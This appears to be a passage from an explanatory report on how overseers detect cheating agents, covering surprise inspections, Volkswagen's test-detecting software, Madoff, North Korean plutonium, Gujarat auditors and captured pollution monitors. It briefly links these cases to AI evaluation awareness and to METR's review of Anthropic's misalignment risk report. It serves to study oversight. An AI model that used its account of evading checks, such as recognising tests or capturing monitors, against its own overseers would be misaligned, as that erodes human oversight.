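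| Type of inspection | Change in share of stalls selling any hake | Cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable schedule | −19.2 points | $4.51 |
| Predictable schedule | −6.0 points | $13.11 |
| Low frequency | −16.2 points | $4.13 |
| High frequency | −7.0 points | $17.79 |

If unpredictable and predictable schedules worked equally well, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 4 percent of the time. Varying the inspection days cost only about 10 percent more, mainly because inspectors had to be on call for longer, so it was much better value.

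Inspectors did not follow the plan exactly, which weakens this result. They never reached about three in ten of the circuits they were supposed to visit. Among circuits meant to get frequent visits, those on unpredictable schedules averaged 5.0 over the month, compared with 3.5 for those on predictable schedules, so some of the advantage of unpredictability may come from extra visits.

Still, vendors' behaviour fits the simpler explanation that they learned where the inspectors went and sold elsewhere. The same vendor was more likely to sell hake at markets and on weekdays that inspectors had not visited, at least in the second half of the month. Moving misconduct to what the overseer doesn't check is called displacement. The inspectors had some choice about which markets to visit, so this part of the evidence is not experimental.

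### Can an overseer check too often?

The more surprising claim in the Chilean study is that frequent visits did less good than infrequent ones. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain it with a model of learning. A vendor earns $v$ from selling hake and pays $F$ if an inspector fines her. Her estimate of the chance of a visit, $\theta$, rises with the share of days on which she has seen one. If she sells openly, she expects to make

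$$v - F\theta$$

She can also hide the fish, which costs her $c$ in trouble and lost customers but lets her escape the fine with probability $g$. She then expects to make

$$v - F\theta(1 - g) - c$$

The model assumes that $g$ rises with every visit a vendor sees, because she learns where inspectors look and which excuses they accept. So each visit discourages her from selling because she learns that inspectors are likely to come, but it also encourages her because she learns how to fool them.

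The numbers from the factory example can illustrate this. Let $v$ be 10 and $F$ be 50, so that a vendor who sells and pays the fine loses 40, and let hiding cost 1. A vendor who expects a visit on one day in four would lose 2.5 on average by selling openly, so she stops. Once she has seen enough visits to learn how to escape half the fines, she can expect to make 2.75 by hiding the fish, so she starts again. But if the visits have also persuaded her that inspectors come on two days in five, she would lose 1 on average even with hiding, so she still doesn't sell. Extra visits could therefore either lead her to start selling again or keep her from doing so.

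In the researchers' simulations, frequent visits work better at first, then worse for a while as vendors learn to hide the fish, then better again once vendors have nothing left to learn. The ban lasts only a month, so it might well have ended while frequent visits were still working worse.

The evidence for this is weaker than the study's abstract implies. The gap between 16.2 and 7.0 points is large, but a gap at least that large would arise by chance 28 percent of the time if frequency made no difference. The researchers registered the experiment in advance, but not their tests of the learning model. They have good evidence that vendors learned to hide fish as the number of visits increased, but they haven't established that the regulator would have done better by sending fewer inspectors.

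An experiment in India suggests the opposite. For *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (2019), Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues worked with police in the state of Rajasthan on a campaign against drunk driving at 183 police stations in 11 districts. Some stations always put their checkpoint at the single best location, and others rotated it among three. The researchers also varied how often the police set up checkpoints.

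Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17 percent and night-time deaths by 25 percent over a two-month crackdown and the six weeks after it, according to the trial's public record (Banerjee 2017). Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect, evidently because drivers learned where they were. Accidents and deaths are better measures than arrests, because a drunk driver who takes a back road to avoid the police can still crash. The researchers estimated that the police should put half their checks on roads that had less drunk driving to begin with, since drivers would otherwise switch to those roads.

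J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, reports that more frequent checks made the rotating checkpoints more effective but did not improve the fixed ones. The most likely reason for the contrast with Chile is that a breathalyser is hard to fool. Drivers learn little from repeated checks that would help them pass the next one, whereas fish vendors learn that inspectors don't open the cooler. If so, an overseer whose checks have loopholes should close the loopholes before adding more visits. It can also vary what it examines as well as when it arrives.

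### Drug plants abroad

Pharmaceutical companies, unlike fish vendors and drunk drivers, have compliance departments. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects their plants worldwide. It usually arrives at American plants without warning but has usually given foreign plants notice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, testified in December 2019 that this notice could be as long as 12 weeks and might let manufacturers fix problems before the inspectors came.

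In 2014, the FDA's office in India began experimenting with short-notice and unannounced inspections. In *Bottle of Lies* (2019), the journalist Katherine Eban describes inspectors who arrived a day early, on a Sunday, at a plant owned by the drug maker Ranbaxy and found staff backdating documents for the inspection. Eban reports that the rate of inspections ending in the FDA's most serious grade rose by almost 60 percent under the programme, which the agency closed in 2015.

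The Sunday visit is direct evidence that some companies use advance notice to fabricate records. The 60 percent figure is harder to interpret because the FDA didn't assign the surprise visits at random. It may have sent its toughest inspectors or picked plants it already suspected. The figure also measures only what inspectors found, not whether plants became safer.

In May 2025 the FDA said it would make more unannounced visits to foreign plants. It noted that it found serious deficiencies at these plants more than twice as often as at American ones, even though the foreign plants had time to prepare. That is a reason to worry about the foreign plants, but it is weak evidence of how much advance notice matters, because the two groups may differ in many other ways.

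### KPMG: the inspection list leaked

Inspectors who check auditors' work need to keep secret which audits they will pick, but they can announce their visits because the work they examine is already finished. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, inspects a selection of each large firm's audits every year and tells the firm which ones only shortly beforehand.

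The accounting firm KPMG had done badly in these inspections for several years, and it recruited people from the PCAOB. Prosecutors alleged that one of these recruits, a former inspections leader, had given KPMG confidential information before she left the regulator in 2015, and that she then got more from Jeffrey Wada, a former colleague who still worked there. International Accounting Bulletin reports that the PCAOB passed Wada over for promotion early in 2017, and that he sent her his CV and asked for help getting a job at KPMG. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he texted her in February that he had "the grocery list", meaning the full list of that year's inspections. She shared it with a colleague, who passed it to senior partners so that KPMG could improve the listed audits.

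The scheme came to light because a KPMG partner learned that one of her audits was on the list and reported it to her supervisor. The matter then reached the firm's lawyers.

A jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, of wire fraud in March 2019, and Wada received a nine-month sentence. Both convictions were later thrown out. The wire fraud law covers schemes to take money or property, and in 2022 a federal appeals court held in another case that confidential information about a regulator's plans is not property. In December 2023, the same court granted the prosecutors' request to send Wada's and Middendorf's cases back for dismissal, according to King & Spalding's *Second Circuit Remands Appeals of Former PCAOB Inspection Leader* (2023). Bloomberg Government reports that the trial court later threw out the convictions of four others who had pleaded guilty, including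 the former inspections leader.

These rulings were about what the fraud law covers, and they did not find that the list had stayed secret. In a June 2019 settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, KPMG had already admitted using the stolen information. The $50 million it paid also covered cheating by its staff on internal training exams.

A leaked inspection list can harm an overseer more than a published one. If the PCAOB had given KPMG the list openly, the regulator would have known that the listed audits were unusually well polished. Because it believed the list was secret, it had reason to treat those audits as a fair sample of the firm's work and to conclude from better results that KPMG had improved. The inspections would then have left the regulator with a less accurate picture of the firm than it had before.

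An overseer can make leaks less likely by choosing audits late, telling few people, and watching staff who are looking for jobs with the firms they inspect. It can also test for leaks by keeping a few extra audits off the main list. If the results are much better for audits on the list than for the extra ones, the list has probably leaked.

### What surprise costs

Unannounced visits can waste a lot of time because the engineer who understands the process may be on holiday, or the records may be in another building. Foreign inspections often need visas and the host government's cooperation, which can reveal the visit in advance. The technicians who service air monitors need a timetable, and the Chilean inspectors had to stay on call. A surprise visit can also offend honest people whose help the overseer needs, though none of the experiments above measured this.

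How much notice an overseer can give depends on how long the agent would need to hide the evidence. A vendor can move a box of fish in seconds, so even a few minutes' warning may ruin the check. Twelve weeks is long enough to rewrite a laboratory's records, but probably not to rebuild a badly designed plant. An overseer can also use announced visits to interview staff and go through complicated records, then make a smaller number of surprise visits to test whether what it saw was typical. Researchers in Gujarat, India, used unannounced backchecks in this way to test the readings pollution auditors had reported.

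Secret timing is not enough if the agent can recognise a check once it begins. The Chilean vendors put away their fish for inspectors but sold it to mystery shoppers, who looked like ordinary customers. AI developers face a similar problem with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise or suspect that it is being tested.

Random checks also deter less as the prize grows. If a single violation were worth 1,000 to the factory instead of 10, and the penalty for getting caught stayed at 40, the inspector would have to visit on more than 96 percent of days to deter it. An overseer can raise the penalty, but only up to what the agent has to lose. Surprise inspections alone are therefore unlikely to stop the patient agent that Axelrod described, which waits for a large prize.

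## How can an overseer get evidence the agent does not control?

An unannounced check fails if the agent can recognise it, and a surprise request for records fails if the agent writes them. In both cases the overseer needs an independent channel, meaning a source of evidence that the agent neither supplies nor controls.

### Volkswagen: software that detected the test

A manufacturer needs a certificate from the EPA to sell a new car in the United States, and another from the California Air Resources Board to sell it in California. The manufacturer tests the car's emissions and submits the results. In the main test, the car runs on rollers in a laboratory, following a fixed, published sequence of speeds.

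In 2006, Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market, where the limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx, which contribute to smog) was about to become much stricter. According to a statement of facts the company agreed with the Justice Department in 2017, supervisors realised they could not meet the limit with an engine that enough customers would want. Engineers working under them wrote software that recognised the published sequence of speeds used in the emissions test. The software ran the emissions controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount of NOx. When some engineers objected, a supervisor decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught.

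More laboratory tests would not have exposed this, even if regulators had run them without warning, because the Volkswagens would have falsely passed those too. The EPA's rules did call for tests on cars that had covered at least 50,000 miles, but those tests also took place on rollers, and no American rule required a road test for cars.

The evidence came from people who were looking for something else. European researchers had found that diesel cars emitted four to seven times the European limits on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, wanted to show European legislators that diesels could emit less (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016, *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*). It therefore paid West Virginia University about $69,000 to test European diesels sold in the United States, where the limits were tighter.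 West Virginia University (2019) later wrote in a set of slides that serendipity played a major role.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) reported the results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*. In spring 2013 they fitted portable instruments to three cars, two of them Volkswagens, and drove them over highway, city and mountain routes in California. They also had the Volkswagens tested on rollers in the state regulator's laboratory.

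| Car | NOx on the road | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit in the mountains | Not tested |

The laboratory results made the road results much harder to dismiss. They showed that the emissions controls on these particular cars worked, so a broken part could not easily explain the higher emissions on the road. The team also ran its portable instruments alongside the laboratory's and got similar readings. Starting the road tests with warm engines should have lowered the road readings, because cold engines usually emit more NOx.

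Thompson and colleagues still did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. Their caution was reasonable, because hills and hard acceleration raise a diesel's emissions, and even the BMW did badly in the mountains.

Some invented numbers show how far such a measurement can take an overseer. Suppose a regulator thinks that one diesel model in ten contains cheating software. Laboratory passes don't change that estimate, because every model passes. Suppose also that 95 percent of dishonest models go far over the limit on the road, but so do 20 percent of honest ones. After a bad road result, the chance that the model is dishonest is

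$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.20} \approx 0.35$$

That is enough to justify an investigation but not a punishment. If the regulator can then rule out most innocent explanations, so that only 2 percent of honest models would still look this bad, the figure rises to 84 percent. California's regulator spent the next year and a half doing roughly this.

### What the measurement did and what the threat did

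Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014 and formed a task force. Supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. By the end of April the task force was briefing a supervisor on the fines the company might face if regulators found out. In October, employees told the California regulator that driving patterns and technical problems explained the gap. In December the company announced a voluntary recall. Around the same time it was updating the software in cars already on the road, which it told regulators would improve the cars, but the update also made the software better at recognising a test.

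The regulator kept asking more specific questions and running more tests of its own. Eventually American regulators threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models. In August 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for a meeting in California, hoping to win approval while keeping the cheating secret. At the meeting on 19 August, an employee disregarded the instructions and revealed that some cars treated their exhaust differently on rollers than on the road. A supervisor formally admitted the cheating on 3 September. The California Air Resources Board's later announcement, *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, credited the university's analysis with raising the question.

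A comparison with Volkswagen's larger diesel engine, which its subsidiary Audi had developed, helps show whether the road test or the threat produced the admission. In January 2015, the California regulator refused to approve 2016 models with this engine until Audi confirmed that they did not have the same problem. The threat was much the same, but the university had not tested any car with the larger engine. On 24 March, Audi employees assured the regulator that the cars were fine, and it approved them the next day, although they also had cheating software.

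Volkswagen's diesel cars with the larger engine went on sale with the regulator's approval, and only a new test exposed them. In late September 2015, the EPA began testing every 2015 and 2016 diesel model on the American market with procedures designed to find software that cheats emissions tests. According to the agencies' November announcement, which ScienceBlog reproduced, this testing led directly to the charges over the larger engine. Volkswagen denied the charges the same day, but Audi conceded them to the EPA 17 days later.

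Regulators had a damning measurement of the smaller engine for more than a year, but Volkswagen gave them excuses until they put sales at risk. When they put sales of the larger engine at risk without a measurement, Volkswagen gave them a false assurance. Regulators could use the measurement to tell which answers to reject, and their power to withhold approval meant Volkswagen would lose sales if it kept giving those answers. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because California's engineers had also learned a good deal by August 2015, and the first disclosure came from one employee who broke ranks, without whom the company might have held out longer.

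The outside test cost only $69,000. Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. But the $69,000 covered a single test that happened to find something. To catch the next case, a regulator would also have to road-test many models that comply with the rules, and would need staff to pursue every odd result.

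### Madoff: nobody checked that the trades existed

An overseer can sometimes check an agent's claims against records that other parties already keep, without new instruments. When somebody buys shares, the seller has a record of the trade, and so does the depository that holds the shares. Anyone with the authority to request these records can compare them with what the buyer reported.

Bernard Madoff, a prominent New York broker, ran a Ponzi scheme, in which he paid investors with other investors' money. He told them he was earning steady returns by trading shares and options. He confessed in December 2008. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009), by the inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, explained how the agency had missed the fraud. Since 1992, the SEC had received six substantial complaints about Madoff,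 one of them with about 30 warning signs. It had carried out two investigations and three examinations, but had not verified his trading with an independent third party in any of them.

The SEC had several chances to check Madoff's claims against evidence he did not control. In 1992, examiners got the depository's records from Madoff instead of from the depository. In the first of two examinations in 2004 and 2005, examiners drafted a letter asking the brokers' self-regulatory body for trading data, but didn't send it because the data would take too long to review. In the second, an official contacted the institution that Madoff claimed had cleared his trades, and it replied that his account showed no activity in the period. The official did not follow this up, and the examiners on the case testified that they never saw the reply. Investigators working from the most detailed complaint later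 learned that Madoff had held no options on a date they had asked about, but they did nothing further either.

Kotz judged that any of these inquiries would have exposed the fraud if the staff had pursued it. That is easier to judge after a confession, but in two of them the staff already had the damaging answer. They needed little financial expertise to see that an active trader should have a record of trades. The investigators were inexperienced and thought the complaint implausible from the start. When they caught Madoff in contradictions, they usually asked him to explain and accepted what he told them. Kotz found no evidence that bribery or personal ties had influenced their work.

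Several private firms looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest, even though they had no power to demand documents. Their task was easier in one respect, since an investor can walk away on a suspicion while a regulator has to prove its case. That difference helps explain why the SEC did not charge Madoff, but it doesn't explain why the SEC didn't send the letters.

The examinations also backfired. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, and Kotz found that this reassured them. If the SEC had never examined him, they would have known that nobody had checked.

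### North Korea: samples that contradicted the declaration

Physical evidence can be harder to falsify than a record. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In May 1992, North Korea gave the agency its first declaration of nuclear material. The country said it had extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel in a single campaign, in 1990. It showed the plutonium and the liquid waste from this work to inspectors, who took samples.

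The mixture of isotopes in plutonium depends on how long the fuel has spent in the reactor, and extracting the plutonium leaves traces of the same mixture in the waste. If North Korea's declaration was true, the plutonium should have matched both the waste and the fuel's stated history. By July the IAEA had found that it matched neither, according to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993). The composition of the waste indicated that North Korea had more plutonium than it had declared.

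North Korea chose what to declare but could not alter the isotopes in waste it had already produced. It presumably underestimated how much a laboratory could learn from samples of that waste, or it would have told a story that fitted them.

But the samples could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, and a bomb takes kilograms. To find out, the IAEA wanted to examine two sites where it suspected North Korea had put other waste. At one, inspectors had seen what looked like a one-storey building, but the agency later received information that it had a floor below ground. North Korea refused access, partly because the sites were military and partly because the agency had used information from a third party. The agency answered that its own samples had raised the doubts, so it could not ignore what others had told it. Time's *Bomb Brigades* linked the agency's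 firmness to its earlier failure to notice Iraq's weapons programme.

In March 1993, a month after the agency formally demanded access, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. It suspended the withdrawal in June but continued to restrict inspections. Measurements of selected fuel rods in the reactor would still have shown whether anyone had removed fuel in earlier years. In May 1994, North Korea began unloading the rods without letting inspectors select and secure the ones they needed. Within weeks the inspectors had permanently lost the chance to do so, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994).

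The inspectors' measurement was at least as good as the one used to catch Volkswagen. But Volkswagen needed the regulator's approval to sell its cars, while the IAEA had little that North Korea needed. The IAEA could suspend technical assistance and report the matter to the UN Security Council. North Korea responded to the suspension by leaving the agency.

### China: the same monitors, with officials out of the way

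A study of air pollution in China gives a better idea than these dramatic cases of how much difference an independent source of evidence makes on average. Local officials had strong career reasons to report clean air, and their environmental bureaus collected the readings and sent them to the central government. Nobody validated the figures, so a bureau could leave out the worst hours or report a lower number. In 2008 the US embassy in Beijing began to publish its own hourly readings of fine particles, which were typically higher than the official ones, and the public began to doubt the government's data.

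The central government responded with a network that sends pollution readings to it and to the public in real time. Cities joined on different dates, and most of the cities with older data had joined by January 2013 or January 2014. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, used these dates to estimate how much pollution officials had been hiding. There is no reason for true pollution to jump on the day a city changes its reporting system, so if reported pollution jumps that day, the new system is the likely cause.

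After monitoring was automated at 654 stations in 123 cities, reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose immediately by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, to an average of 99.5. The earlier reports had therefore omitted about a third of the pollution. The cities kept their existing PM10 instruments, so new equipment doesn't explain the rise. Satellite measurements of haze, like those that exposed the gap on unmonitored days in the United States, showed no jump.

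In the working-paper version of the study, Greenstone and colleagues considered other possible explanations for the jump. The new system required more hours of data for each daily average, but they found that this could not account for the jump. Some cities might have chosen a convenient date to switch, so they looked separately at the 84 that waited for the deadline and found an even larger rise of 57 micrograms. The size of the rise is less certain than its direction. The estimate was 28 micrograms for the first wave of cities and 65 for the second, and many cities had stopped reporting for a couple of months while they installed the new equipment.

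The pattern across pollutants and cities suggests that officials responded to incentives. Their scores nearly always depended on PM10. For two gases that rarely affected the scores, the researchers found a rise of only 6 percent in one and no clear change in the other. Of the 74 cities with enough data to study individually, 33 showed a statistically clear jump. Poorer and more polluted cities tended to hide more. A measure of local corruption predicted little, so officials' reputations would not have helped an overseer much in deciding whose figures to doubt.

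The Chinese government expected the network to cost more than 2 billion yuan, roughly $300 million. Most of this paid for instruments to measure pollutants that the old stations had not covered, so the change in reporting presumably cost much less. The data could still be corrupted. Chinese media have reported people spraying water near monitors to clean the air around them, and local officials could also put pressure on the firms that later ran the stations.

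### What makes a channel independent

An overseer who collects evidence in person may still be relying on the agent. The SEC's examiners collected the depository's records themselves, but they got them from Madoff, who could have changed them. In China, the instruments stayed in place, but the data improved because the readings no longer passed through people who had a reason to change them. Overseers would therefore benefit from tracing each piece of evidence from the event to themselves and checking where the agent could have interfered with it.

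The agent may also be able to destroy evidence it cannot falsify. As Volkswagen prepared to confess, one of its lawyers hinted that engineers should "check" their documents before an order to preserve them arrived. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of files. The company later recovered many of them, but investigators could not have counted on that. Nobody at Volkswagen could delete the university's measurements. Overseers should secure copies or samples before asking questions that reveal their suspicions, because the agent has most reason to destroy evidence once it knows what they are looking for.

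The agent's knowledge of a measurement matters as much as who takes it. Volkswagen knew exactly what the laboratory test involved and designed software to pass it, but it had not prepared for instruments on the road. Surprise becomes less effective with use, because the agent learns something about a hidden source from each accusation based on it. Axelrod's reasoning about when to use a secret resource therefore applies here. Carder and colleagues suggested surprise test sequences, or sequences that regulators change from time to time.

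Comparing several independent pieces of evidence is useful even if the agent expects it, because a cheating agent has to make all of them fit the same false story. North Korea would have had to make the plutonium, the waste and the reactor's history consistent, and Madoff would have needed false records at institutions he did not run. An overseer can notice that two records disagree without being as clever as the agent, although it may need an expert to work out why.

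Outsiders have aims of their own, and an agent will point this out. North Korea, for example, accused IAEA officials of joining a hostile country's plot. The best answer to such accusations is evidence that a sceptic could reproduce. It also helps if the outsider would have preferred a different result. The group that paid for the Volkswagen test had hoped to show that diesels could be clean, so it is hard to accuse it of looking for a scandal.

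The main burden is often the time it takes to follow up on discrepancies. Most have innocent causes, and the IAEA resolved several minor ones with North Korea in the ordinary way. An overseer can limit the work by checking a sample. Kotz was considering a rule for the SEC under which examiners would verify a sample of trades or balances with third parties whenever someone made a specific allegation of fraud.

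## Who should choose and pay the inspector?

Most independent channels need somebody to run them, and the agent can try to win that person over. Enron chose and paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, whose partners kept their worst doubts about Fastow's funds from the directors. Economists call it collusion when a monitor protects the agent it should be checking, whether their bargain is explicit or tacit. The monitor may do this for an outright bribe or simply in the hope of keeping a client.

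### What silence is worth

Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, added a monitor to the usual pair of principal and agent. The principal, an owner who lacks the time or skill to watch the agent, hires the monitor to do it. The monitor sometimes finds hard evidence, which she can hide but can't forge. So when she reports that she found nothing, she may be telling the truth or doing the agent a favour.

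The factory example from the inspection game shows how much that favour can be worth. Here the regulator takes the owner's role. Once the monitor has proof of dumping, her silence is worth 50 to the factory, which keeps its gain of 10 and avoids a loss of 40. The factory will pay her up to 50 for her silence, so the regulator has to make an honest report worth at least that much to her.

The regulator can get away with less if favours lose value on the way. The monitor may not dare to take cash, for example, and a vague promise of a job in three years may be worth less to her than it costs the factory. If only a fraction $k$ of what the factory spends reaches her as a benefit, the reward $r$ for producing evidence has to satisfy

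$$r \ge 50k$$

Bans on gifts and later employment lower $k$, as does rotating inspectors before they befriend the people they inspect. In Tirole's model, an owner who leaves the monitor and agent nothing to bargain over does at least as well as one who allows some collusion.

A regulator that raises fines without changing its inspectors' pay therefore increases what they can earn by selling their silence. If the factory stood to lose 90 instead of 40, for example, the monitor's silence would be worth 100. Rewarding inspectors for evidence is also risky if they can fake it, because they may invent violations or threaten an honest plant with invented ones.

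### Hiding the monitor's price

Many overseers pay inspectors a salary instead, and dismiss any inspector they catch lying. Suppose the job pays $w$ more than the inspector could earn elsewhere, and a false report comes to light with probability $q$. She will turn down any bribe smaller than $qw$. To stop the dumping, the regulator only needs her price to reach 10, because a bribe of 10 uses up everything the factory gains:

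$$qw \ge 10$$

If every false report is discovered, a premium of 10 is enough. If only one in five is discovered, the premium has to be 50, and if none are, no salary is high enough. The regulator also has to pay the premium to every inspector, including those at plants that would never offer a bribe.

Ortner and Chassang (2018), in *Making Corruption Harder*, showed that an overseer can sometimes save much of this money by keeping the agent unsure of the monitor's incentives. Suppose every false report is discovered. The regulator secretly pays the premium of 10 to one inspector in five, chosen at random, and pays the others the going rate. A factory that offers a token bribe gains 10 four times in five, but one time in five the inspector reports the bribe and the factory loses 40, so on average it gains nothing. If it offers 10 to be safe, it also gains nothing. The premium costs the regulator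 an average of 2 per inspector instead of 10, and a finer spread of premiums would cut that to about 1.1.

Heavier penalties make this scheme cheaper. If the factory stood to lose 90, the regulator would need to pay the premium to only one inspector in ten.

The scheme fails if inspectors can prove what they earn. An inspector without the premium could show the factory her payslip, and the two could then agree on a small bribe that would otherwise have been too risky to offer. Ortner and Chassang also warned that random incentives don't always help. Agents may already be unsure which monitors they can bribe, and the best policy depends on this uncertainty, which the overseer can't observe. They proposed a test that doesn't require the overseer to verify any reports. Under this test, a small change in monitors' incentives is an improvement if, other things equal, it brings in more reports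 of wrongdoing.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the court that created the system barred auditors from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their licences for filing false reports.

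Still, the regulator considered the audits so unreliable that it hardly reviewed them. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the audit system for about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them from a central pool at a flat fee of about $900. Engineering colleges then backchecked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings by measuring the same pollutants in the same places, typically about ten days later. The auditors knew the odds of a backcheck, but the visits were unannounced.

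In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, as measured by the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800, and the least accurate quarter $700, so the average fee stayed the same.

The other plants, the control group, kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges made surprise backchecks at some of these plants too. The auditors had not known this could happen, and the results did not affect their pay, so the comparison showed how they behaved when they expected nobody to check.

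They often made the numbers up. For the dust that boilers emit, auditors in the control group reported that 93 percent of plants met the legal limit, while the backchecks found that 59 percent exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just under the limit:

| Dust readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit | In auditors' reports | In backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Control plants | 73% | 19% |
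| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

A reading just under the limit attracts little attention. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor only protecting dirty clients would have no reason to make clean ones look worse, so some auditors had probably not measured anything.

Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to do so. Their honesty depended more on the arrangement than on who they were. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the new system made auditors from the same firm report more pollution.

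The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants, and the dirtiest plants had made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit, and it had cut off water or electricity at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study. If the regulator had ignored bad reports, honest auditors would have given plants little reason to clean up.

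### Which part of the package worked?

The Gujarat experiment can't separate the effects of its reforms. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and backchecks together, so no group of plants had, for example, backchecks without random assignment. A year later they added accuracy pay for the same plants, and they had some non-experimental evidence that it improved reporting further.

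Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business even with occasional backchecks. If a central pool paid well but nobody checked the readings, a plant could secretly pay the auditor extra. Even if the regulator assigned auditors at random, they couldn't do honest work for a fee that didn't cover the laboratory bill.

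The amounts support their view that higher pay alone would not have been enough. Auditors received roughly $420 more per audit than the control plants reported paying, but the researchers estimated that an auditor who had previously measured nothing would spend about $520 more to do the job properly. On those averages, without backchecks, an auditor would have come out ahead financially by taking the larger fee and still inventing numbers. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high, as the condition $qw \ge 10$ predicts.

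About three in ten plants in each group filed no audit, and the new system did not clearly change that proportion. The plants were also small or medium-sized, and the experiment lasted only two years, which gave them little time to win over auditors they had not chosen. Larger organisations can offer a monitor much more than an audit fee. Duflo and colleagues mention another study, which compared two agencies' credit ratings for the same companies. One agency charged the companies it rated, and the other charged investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake.

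### Chinese cities and their new monitors

China's automated network had stopped cities from editing their pollution figures, but the cities' environmental bureaus still ran the stations. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government therefore took nearly 1,500 stations away from the bureaus and hired six private firms to run them.

Beijing tried to keep the firms independent. It chose them by national tender and paid their costs itself. It assigned each firm cities in several distant provinces, partly because officials thought this would make the firm less likely to form close ties with local governments.

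*Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that the cities instead formed those ties through ordinary purchasing contracts, which they could offer because the six firms were major suppliers of environmental monitoring equipment. After the reform, the probability that a city had given a contract to the firm running its stations rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 percent.

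The increase in contracts came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion, meaning 57 or under at the time of the National People's Congress. Fisman and colleagues found no increase where leaders were 58 or older. Clean air figures help a leader's chances of promotion. A firm with technicians already in a city may be able to serve it more cheaply, which would be an innocent reason for the contracts, but the leader's age shouldn't affect what equipment costs.

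After a city signed a contract with its monitor, the stations also recorded cleaner air, but satellite measurements showed no change. Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion undid between 65 and 130 percent of the reform's gain in cities that signed these contracts.

Cities then put less pressure on the polluters whose smoke most affected the readings. They took fewer enforcement actions over air pollution against companies within 15 kilometres of a station, compared with companies 30 to 45 kilometres away. Enforcement over noise and water pollution did not change in this way, so the cities had not lost interest in the environment generally.

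This evidence is weaker than Gujarat's because the cities decided when to sign contracts. A firm might have lowered its readings first to win business later. Fisman and colleagues argue that this would make the measured drop after a contract too small, because some of the drop would already have happened. The 65 to 130 percent figure is a rough calculation. Nobody has a record of a city and its monitor agreeing to anything, but without some kind of bargain, it would take several coincidences to explain the contracts, the leaders' ages, the readings and the enforcement.

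Beijing had barred cities from paying the firms to monitor them, but cities could still pay the same firms for other work. It could have banned those contracts too, although Fisman and colleagues suspect that a ban would have discouraged firms from bidding to run the stations. A plant in Gujarat could also have paid its auditor for other work, but the auditor faced backchecks, and the researchers reallocated auditors at the start of each year. The Chinese firms kept the same cities throughout their three-year contracts.

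### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI developers have begun to let outsiders check their safety claims. In these audits, the agent being checked is the company, not its model. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a report on the risks its models posed. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October.

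*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. The reviewers made small changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions.

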